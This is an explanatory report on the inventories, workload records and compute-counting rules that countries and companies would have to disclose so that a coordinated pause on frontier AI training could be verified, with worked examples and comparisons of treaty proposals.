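# What countries and companies would have to disclose about their compute to verify a coordinated pause on frontier AI training

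## What would a coordinated pause restrict, and why would it be checked through compute?

A coordinated pause on frontier AI training is an agreement between several developers or states to temporarily stop every training run above a stated limit. "Frontier" here means at or near the largest scale yet attempted. The idea became widely known in 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. In 2026, staff and executives of the leading AI companies took up a milder version called "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. No agreement to pause is in force. Most designs for one rely on compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, because a party that had stopped would need a way to show it, and its rivals would need a way to check.

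### Making a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies data, algorithms and compute as the inputs used to build an AI model. The compute comes from specialised chips, many of them graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American firm Nvidia. One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, so developers link thousands of them over a fast network into a cluster that works as a single machine. The cluster is housed in a data centre, which supplies its power and cooling.

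In training, chips pass enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. The first and longest stage, pre-training, traditionally takes most of the compute. Later stages, together called post-training, refine the model's behaviour and skills. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, and a company may run many copies at once. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a data centre may serve customers one week and train a new model the next, with no visible change to the outside of the building.

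The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform in it. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of hardware. For a run on known hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × share of that peak achieved × length of the run in seconds

The third factor allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. Together, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, have a peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. *Training compute thresholds*, a study that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both this hardware-based method and one that works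 from the model's parameters.

Because total compute depends on time as well as the number of chips, a tenth of the chips can reach the same total in ten times as long. 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days. A count of chips on a single day therefore gives an upper limit on the compute a party could use in a given period, but doesn't show how much it used.

### Four designs under one name

People use "pause" and "slowdown" for different restrictions. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) observed in September that the industry had not yet settled whether "paced" development referred to what models can do, how computing power is allocated, or the split between deploying current models and developing new ones. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* (2026) calls the term "vague". Each kind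 of restriction calls for different evidence, so the choice affects what countries and companies would have to disclose.

The simplest design is a ban on training runs above a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring, and below that without approval or monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds, with prohibited levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the assumptions of the example above, the low end is 1,000 H100s running for 29 days, and the high end is a million H100s running for the same time. Two of the four also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which limits how fast any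 one run can accumulate operations.

Under an approval regime, developers may still carry out large training runs, but only with permission. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider confirms the notification before running the job. The board thinks this could grow into a licensing system. Inspectors would have to establish that no unapproved run took place and that the approved run matched the developer's description.

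A cap on research compute limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to research, regardless of the size of any single training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and development (experiments, data generation, and the training of stronger models) and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, capabilities work falls to 20% and customers get 51%. A cap of zero would be a full pause, though the chips could keep running for other purposes. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours caps, proposes this as a stopgap. Companies would make all their compute available to customers and leave idle whatever customers did not use. Caps are flexible, but someone has to classify every job on every chip, and the group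 concedes that regulators would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research.

The last design is to switch the chips off. This is the crudest option and probably the easiest to observe, but it also stops the inference that customers pay for. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably take this form, with inspectors and satellites confirming that the chips are off, because the tools for checking a running data centre are not ready.

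People disagree over whether stopping large runs is enough, because researchers can keep finding better algorithms in small experiments while the runs wait. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump when training resumes, or that a rival could steal in the meantime. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress the group expects once AI does most AI research, by roughly a year. Both estimates come from one model built by people who favour the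 cap, so they are better evidence that the cap would cause a longer delay than of how much longer it would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft addresses the same problem by restricting research into algorithms as well as training.

### Who has asked for what

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause, which the labs did not adopt, was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute defined this threshold loosely. In its answers to readers, it instead wrote "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because an inspector can calculate the size of a training run beforehand but can measure a model's power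 only once the model exists. The institute added that other research, and products already on the market, could continue.

Three years later, the pressure came from inside the companies. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, which no other frontier lab had explicitly done before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The statement, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026),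 contains no threshold or date. Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. The essay called for pacing, which it said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 pause proposal, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. The plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined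 legislation instead. Governments could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk, which comes close to an approval regime. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to help improve its successors.

Other critics thought this did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through fog near a precipice and wants the driver to stop.

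### Why a promise would not hold by itself

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer gains 4 points if it continues while its rival pauses, 3 if both pause, 2 if both continue, and 1 if it pauses alone. Whatever its rival does, it gains one more point by continuing than by pausing. Both therefore continue and gain 2 points each, when they could have gained 3 by both pausing, and signing a promise to pause would not change these payoffs.

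The chance of being caught changes the incentive to cheat. Suppose cheating earns 4 points if it goes undetected and 2 if inspectors catch it and the rival resumes training. If they catch it with probability *d*, cheating is worth 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*), or 4 − 2*d*, on average. That is less than the 3 points for honest pausing when *d* is greater than one half. If the payoff for getting ahead rises from 4 to 12, *d* must be greater than nine tenths. The figures are arbitrary, but the reasoning applies to other figures with the same ranking. An agreement can therefore survive even if checks miss some violations, provided they catch cheating often enough and before the cheat has secured a lasting lead.

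A government that feared losing control of its own AI might reject that ranking and prefer a joint pause to racing ahead alone. It would still have no reason to pause on trust, since pausing alone would remain its worst outcome. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues more generally that restraint is rational only for a side that has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, also treats verification as a source of confidence that others are keeping their commitments.

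### Why compute is the thing to check

Models are hard to inspect directly. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince an outside party. Data and algorithms are also hard to police, because anyone can copy them and send them abroad in minutes.

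Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four consequences of chips being physical objects. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it detectable. An owner or a government can deny someone access to hardware much more easily than to an algorithm. Chips and operations can be counted, so one party can report figures that another can compare. And very few firms can make the most advanced chips, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufacturing about 90% of them, according to the UN board. The board also reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so developers who want to stay at the frontier have had to keep acquiring more of the compute that an inspector would count.

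Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That holds better for the quantity of hardware than for its use, because it is much harder to prove to a suspicious rival what a chip has been computing. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" in the Carnegie discussion.

Amodei gives the main role in verification to embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. They could learn things about a company's conduct that chip counts would not show, but they can only watch the machines they know about. Lifland's case for compute records starts from this limit. The obvious way to cheat on almost any pacing rule, including one that never mentions compute, is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to verify that the compute they can see is being used as the company claims, and that the company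 is using no other compute. On this view, the other checks depend on compute records. Only the extreme option of turning the chips off would remove the need to know how they are divided among uses, and even then somebody would have to know where all the chips were.

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. The European Commission uses training compute to help decide which models fall under its rules for general-purpose AI, but calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May. Sastry and colleagues point out that specialised systems can be dangerous with a small fraction of frontier compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a dispute among experts over whether to count only pre-training or to add post-training and inference. It treats a compute threshold as an "initial filter"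 for models that may pose a high risk. A fixed limit also becomes looser over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of each operation. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate.

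## What would countries and companies have to declare?

Inspectors could not check any of these designs without a list of chips to start from. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US export controls, the semiconductor-policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich says that checking data centres without knowing where they and their chips are is like "finding a needle in a haystack". Under a pause agreement, the parties would have to supply the list themselves.

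Countries and companies would make two kinds of declaration. An inventory declaration states which chips a party has, where they are and who controls them. A workload declaration states what work those chips have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the two separately, partly because workload declarations are much more sensitive. They can contain a developer's algorithms and model weights (the parameters that training produces), which a competitor could use immediately. A list of data centres is less useful to a thief, though an enemy could use it to choose military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union took the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

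Inventories are also more common in proposals than usage reports. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include a register of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use.

### The inventory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has one of the more specific lists of what to declare. Governments would register the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above a small size, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.

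A chip count is of little use without the chip types, because chips differ widely in speed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says a verifier could also measure memory and the links between devices. Serial numbers let an inspector pick chips from the list at random and look for them in the racks, and they make it harder to show the same chips at two sites. Baker and colleagues consider a register of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary.

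With an address, inspectors know which building to visit. Remote location checks are much less precise. Nvidia plans such checks for cloud firms outside the United States, but has given no start date. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, the checks might reveal that a shipment was in the wrong country, but could not distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

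The draft treaty's register has no entry for a site's power capacity, which would be worth adding because the electricity supplier has its own record of it. *How to Catch a GPU* equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any AI chip as a multiple of one H100. An operator that declares 20,000 H100s should therefore need about 20 megawatts. If the site has a 60-megawatt connection, the operator may have room to grow, a lot of other equipment, or undeclared chips, and inspectors would want to know which.

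Networking data show which chips could work on the same training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let developers train a model across several sites. A list of buildings would show four sites with 5,000 chips each as four modest clusters, but data on the links between them would show whether a developer could use them as one cluster of 20,000.

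The register also has to identify who controls each chip, and often several parties do. One company may own it, another may run the building (the host), and a third may rent the computing time (the tenant). The research group Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A register that listed only owners would show almost no compute for these two leading developers. It would also overstate Google DeepMind's compute, because DeepMind uses only part of its parent company's enormous fleet. Declarations from developers alone would miss most AI compute, since frontier labs don't use most of it, according to another Epoch AI article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

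All of this describes a stock of chips on one day. To keep it current, the parties would also have to report what comes in and goes out:

chips now = chips at the last count + purchases and transfers in − transfers out − certified destructions

The sender and the receiver should both record each movement of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a system in which countries declare their existing chips when they join and inspectors track new ones from the factory, so a manufacturer's record of a sale can confirm the buyer's record. Under the draft treaty, a government would give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. For a transfer abroad, the sending and receiving countries would arrange routing, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body.

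A company could easily hide working chips by declaring them broken. At 40% of their peak speed, 5,000 H100s hidden this way could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. The draft treaty therefore counts broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

### Planned runs and records of use

Inspectors can compare the notice of a planned run with the hardware reserved for it. For any run above its monitoring level, the draft treaty requires disclosure of all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP before the run starts. Suppose a developer announces a run of 10²³ FLOP but reserves 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Those chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, a hundred times the stated amount, so the developer would have to explain the difference.

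Workload records cover what happened afterwards. Dean and Larsen propose that a company log the chip type, time window and GPU-hours used for every job (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For a research job, the company would also record the person responsible, the code and datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it would record the access key, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output feeds back into training. The last entry matters because a company could describe work as customer service while collecting the outputs as training data.

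Scher and Thiergart describe how such records could rule out a violation. The operator accounts for its chips' time and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − chip-hours of verified work − chip-hours of verified idleness

A lower limit on training compute requires more exact records. A site with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 1.6% of the total, so the operator would have to account for more than 98% of its chips' time to rule out such a run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 69 million chip-hours, more than the site could supply in that time. Under a high limit, inspectors could worry less about any single site of this size, but they would still have to add up the compute used by runs that continued into the next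 period or used several sites.

Companies would also have to provide evidence of idle time. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of a company's compute is idle because it consists of spares, machines out of service and newly installed racks. At the 20,000-chip site, 7% is about 3 million chip-hours, enough for four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies would have to record non-AI work on the same chips, such as a weather simulation, because it would otherwise show up as unexplained time.

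### How the declarations divide the inspectors' task

Baker and colleagues work back from the conclusion that inspectors want to reach, which is that nobody used compute on a large scale in breach of the rules. By "large scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The conclusion follows if every declared use complied with the rules and there were no undeclared uses. Inspectors would therefore have to do the following:

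- **Confirm the declared uses.** They check that the work took place as described, for example that a job reported as inference was not training. They also check that the work was allowed, since a developer might truthfully report a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices.
- **Rule out undeclared uses of declared clusters.** They account for the time of all the chips on the register, as in the calculation above.
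- **Rule out undeclared clusters.** They look for chips that should be on the register and are not, whether in a secret building or in an unlisted hall of a known data centre.

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would detect a false description 90% of the time, unreported work on a declared cluster 80% of the time, and a hidden cluster 30% of the time. A rational cheater would hide a cluster, so the chance of detection is about 30%, however good the other checks are. With the first set of payoffs in the earlier example, inspectors had to catch cheating more than half the time to deter it, so this system would not deter cheating.

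A cheater could also split a violation between hidden and declared chips so that neither part looked large. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

### What each design needs

All four designs need an inventory. They differ mainly in how much inspectors must know about the chips' work.

| Pause design | Inventory | Notice before a run | Records of use |
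|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above a compute threshold | All clusters that could exceed the threshold, alone or linked together | Useful for permitted runs near the threshold | Size of each training run, and enough about other jobs to show that none is training in disguise |
| Approval regime | Same as for a ban | Essential: code, data and estimated size | Evidence that each run followed its approved plan and that no other large run took place |
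| Cap on research compute | Every chip that a company owns or rents | Not needed for the cap itself | Purpose and chip-hours of every job, plus idle time |
| Full shutdown | Every chip above the reporting limit | None | None, but continuing proof that the chips are off |

Under a full shutdown, the only question about a declared cluster is whether anything is running. The draft treaty falls back on shutdown wherever monitoring cannot give enough assurance. The operator turns the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods keep confirming that it stays off. David (in Somerville) sees the tools for checking workloads mainly as a way to let data centres turn back on. On that view, a country that agrees to disclose more about its workloads can keep more of its chips in service.

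Several milder rules would need data that the table does not list. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use a set share of their compute, say 70%, to serve outside customers. Auditors would have to check that those customers were real and that the company was not training on their data or buying AI-generated data from them. The AI Futures Project also suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after its training ended. Auditors would need each model's completion date and have to judge which uses of it counted as research. A ceiling on monthly risk would require outside assessors with the same access as an employee, and compute records would be only part of their evidence.

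Another of the group's ideas is for companies to devote a set share of compute to safety work and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. This would reduce the need to judge whether research is really about safety, because auditors could check that the company had published it. A company could still use that compute for capabilities research, but it would pay for the work and share most of the benefit with its competitors.

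### One cluster, three countries

Rented clusters abroad are hard to assign to one country, because three governments may each have reasonable grounds to count them or to leave them out. In a hypothetical example, Ridgeway, a US company, owns 20,000 H100s in a Gulf state. Marsa, a local firm, runs the building and supplies the power. Ridgeway rents 16,000 of the chips to Corvane, a French AI developer, uses 3,000 for smaller customers and keeps 1,000 as spares.

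| Who files | Where | Inventory data | Data on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeway, the owner | United States | Chip types and serial numbers, purchases, repairs, leases | Chip-hours supplied to each customer, time spent idle |
| Marsa, the host | Gulf state | Chips on site, deliveries and removals, power capacity | Electricity supplied |
| Corvane, the tenant | France | Cluster identifier, number of chips rented, dates | Each job, its purpose and its chip-hours |

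The three governments pass the reports to a joint inspectorate, which matches them by the cluster's identifier. Ridgeway's 20,000 serial numbers should correspond to the chips in Marsa's building. Ridgeway's lease to Corvane covers 34.56 million chip-hours over 90 days, which should equal the total of Corvane's reported jobs and idle time. Marsa's electricity records should be consistent with that amount of work. If Corvane left out a large job, it would have to explain the missing hours some other way, and Ridgeway would have to support that explanation.

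*Governing Through the Cloud* argues for giving compute providers this sort of role, as record keepers and intermediaries between developers and regulators. The role would suit Ridgeway well because the company knows both the hardware and the customer. The arrangement is weaker when the provider and the developer belong to the same corporate group, because their reports are then not independent.

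The governments count the same chips more than once when they add up their national totals. The United States counts chips that its companies own and reports 20,000. The Gulf state counts chips on its soil and also reports 20,000. France counts chips that its companies use and reports 16,000. The three reports add up to 56,000 chips, but the cluster has only 20,000.

Different rules could leave the cluster out of every declaration. If the United States counts only chips on US soil, the Gulf state counts only chips that local firms own, and France counts only chips that French firms own, then none of them reports the cluster, even though each has followed its own rule correctly.

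Private chip counts already have to avoid counting rented chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which an investment firm publishes, counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and does not count them again for tenants. It therefore lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site once, with 550,000 deployed chips, although Google, Anthropic and Reflection rent capacity there. This works for a world total, but it doesn't show how much compute each tenant can use. A treaty register could give each chip one entry listing its site, owner, host and tenant. Inspectors could then sort the register by country or developer without counting any chip twice.

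The parties would still have to decide which country's limit each chip counts toward. The US AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted chips in two ways. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains, it capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries, which means counting chips by location. It also required the largest US cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States, which means counting by the owner's nationality. Neither method would identify a case Goodrich raises in the ChinaTalk discussion, where ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to huge clusters outside China. Only the tenant's name would show that a Chinese company was using those chips.

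A data center's location may not determine whose law applies to it. Air Street Press reports that Saudi officials have promoted "data embassy" zones in which foreign firms could operate under their own national laws. If Marsa's building were in such a zone, the Gulf state might have no power to demand a report on it, and the agreement would have to specify who files instead.

A change of customer during the reporting period can leave another gap. Suppose Corvane's lease ends after 60 days and a developer from a country outside the agreement rents the 16,000 chips for the remaining 30. Unless Ridgeway reports the new customer, the declarations will omit 11.5 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. An inspectorate that matched only chip counts would miss this, because the inventory has not changed and Corvane's report is accurate.

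Baker and colleagues suggest that a duty to report violations could help to establish who is to blame for them. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation before an international inspector does. Reporting it would direct suspicion at the user, while staying silent would suggest that the provider or government may be complicit. Silence would not prove complicity, though, because an honest provider could have missed the violation, and Ridgeway might know very little about what a customer was computing.

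### Baseline, updates and access

The inventories would all have to list the chips held on the same day. If the Gulf state counts its chips on 1 March and the United States does so on 1 April, 2,000 chips shipped from the Gulf to America between those dates will appear in both lists, while chips shipped the other way will appear in neither. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days after it takes effect to file their first register, but its article on the register sets no common counting date, so the parties would have to add one.

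Its commentary also considers a staged start, in which the largest data centres would register within the first 10 days and the next tier within the following 30. Inspectors could then begin with the sites that are easiest to find, but the commentary acknowledges that governments would have more opportunities to hide chips. Freezing transfers from the first day would be a sensible minimum.

Even an accurate baseline goes out of date quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both sides keep adding compute, and assumes for illustration that the stock doubles every six months. At that rate, a party would have about 41% more compute after 90 days, when the draft treaty's next register is due. Growth also makes cheating faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen leader if it started when the pause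 began, but less than six months if it started two years later. These figures depend on assumptions about two imaginary countries, and a treaty that limited chip production would slow the growth. They still suggest that a count of compute from the first year would be a poor estimate of the stock in the third.

More frequent registers would help, but some events would have to be reported before the next register is due. In 90 days, 20,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors would want advance notice of a large run or a transfer. Workload summaries could be more frequent than registers, and Dean and Larsen suggest one every two weeks.

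Most of this information would never need to become public. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish how they divide their compute among uses, the ratios they used to convert between chip types, the auditor's unresolved questions, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. Outsiders could notice an odd change in this public summary, but they would have to trust the auditor about the records behind it.

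Countries and companies would report serial numbers, exact sites, transfers and leases to the inspectorate. Governments have exchanged comparable lists before. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged lists of their capital ships with tonnages, and the 1991 START I treaty on nuclear arms included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. According to the draft treaty's commentary, its precedents as a whole show that such terms are feasible but do not prove that they would work for AI.

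The most sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could review training code and data at the facility but not take away data or storage devices. Baker and colleagues would go further by having secure computers examine weights, data and code and release only a little information, such as whether a training run complied with the rules.

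## How should compute be counted so that reports can be compared?

Two honest companies could carry out the same training run and report totals that differ several-fold, because the total depends on which operations they count and how they convert between types of chip. Companies have no common standard for counting compute as they do for money. CSET has urged standards bodies such as NIST in the United States and the international ISO to write one. Under a pause, the counting rules could determine whether a company had broken the limit.

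### Speed, precision and different chips

The training-compute formula includes the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, also accepts a shortcut in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which leaves this share out and multiplies chip-days by peak speed. If the chips run at 40% of peak, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be reported as 2.5 × 10²⁶. The forum considers calculating the total from the model's architecture and settings more precise and often preferable. An overestimate does little harm in a first screening, but parties that chose different methods could not compare their reports.

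Numerical precision also changes the figure, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The forum recommends counting every operation equally at any precision, because it holds that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. Under that rule, an inspector who assumed 16-bit training would count only about half the operations a site could perform at 8 bits, so every declared speed needs a stated precision.

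To add up different chips, a register needs a conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of that chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Suppose a Chinese chip has a 16-bit peak of 0.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and no faster 8-bit mode. Measured by 16-bit speed, 10,000 of them equal 8,000 H100s. Measured by 8-bit speed, they equal only 4,000, because the H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit mode.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed can also be misleading, because text generation often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export limits, has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but roughly 20% more memory bandwidth. So 10,000 H20s might count as 1,500 H100s for pre-training and as many as 12,000 for generating text. Google's custom chips are also hard to compare with Nvidia's, because their software and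 networking differ and they may achieve a different share of their peak speed.

Under a cap, each state would want a conversion ratio that made its own chips look slow. The parties could limit this by declaring how many chips of each model they have and applying one published conversion table. If they later corrected a ratio, inspectors could recalculate earlier totals from the declared counts.

### Which operations count

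Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers turned from ever larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning, an approach that produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though it is done for training.

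By a rough calculation, generating text can account for most of the compute used in training. A model needs about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token (a word or part of one) and about 6 to learn from it. If a developer trains on one in five of the tokens generated, generation takes 10 operations for every 6 of learning, or 62.5% of the total. Its share of chip time is even larger if it runs less efficiently, reaching 87% if generation runs at 10% of peak speed and learning at 40%. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic or Not to Critic* that attempts are becoming longer and more expensive as tasks grow more complex. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss most of this compute.

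Developers also use existing models to write training text, known as synthetic data. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The new model's own training run can be small because much of the compute behind its abilities went into training the teacher.

The Frontier Model Forum wants a number that indicates what the final model can do, so its count leaves out discarded versions and recomputation (repeating calculations to avoid storing their results). Models that were trained separately and never trained together count separately, even if they work as one product. A developer that builds several variants on the same base model would have to report only the best one in each six-month period.

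In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that such exclusions create loopholes. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for failed runs, evaluations, dataset creation and training teacher models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its reported direct development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model it learned from.

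Both sets of rules allow reasonable approximations, and the forum accepts them if together they change the total by less than 5%. Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised report that an auditor could check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, provided the work does not also improve capabilities. Developers also would not have to count the compute behind models and data that others have released for free. This second exemption would be a serious gap in a pause, because a developer could download a frontier model released by a rival and continue training it with a full compute allowance. Casper and colleagues recognise that regulators may want a separate rule for this case but do not propose one. They suggest counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released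 in the previous six months or so, which would stop it from publishing a half-finished model to reset the count.

### One project, two totals

Suppose Corvane, the imaginary French developer from the earlier example, spends a year building a model on its 16,000 rented H100s. The agreement bans any model that takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Figures in the table are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is 10.

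| Work | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the final model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Recomputation to save memory | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Training a teacher model | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Writing synthetic data with the teacher | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
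| Reinforcement learning: updating parameters | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13.1** | **6.8** | **12.9** |

Corvane is well under the limit by the forum's rules but well over it by the academics'. The forum's total also involves some interpretation, because the forum's brief has no explicit rule for synthetic data, teachers or reinforcement learning. The table leaves out the teacher because Corvane trained it separately, and includes the generated attempts because they were part of training the final model. Without those attempts, the total would be 5.8.

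Estimating compute from peak speed would reverse the forum's result. Pre-training and its recomputation took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 42 million chip-hours at 40% of peak. Multiplying those hours by the full peak speed gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put Corvane over the limit even before counting reinforcement learning.

For a pause, the broader count is the better starting point because inspectors have to account for the chips' time, and a failed run occupies a chip for just as long as a successful one. They would also need figures for the safety training that Casper and colleagues exempt. Corvane could report every line of the table in both FLOP and chip-hours, so the parties would have all the figures even if they disagreed about which lines count toward the limit.

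Casper and colleagues would add a separate threshold for cost. A developer can save compute by paying people to write training data, or save money by having a model write it, so a limit on only one would encourage developers to use more of the other.

### How better algorithms loosen a threshold

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed compute limit loosens in effect. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, a model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C* ÷ *gᵗ* after *t* years. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about 3 for *g*. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

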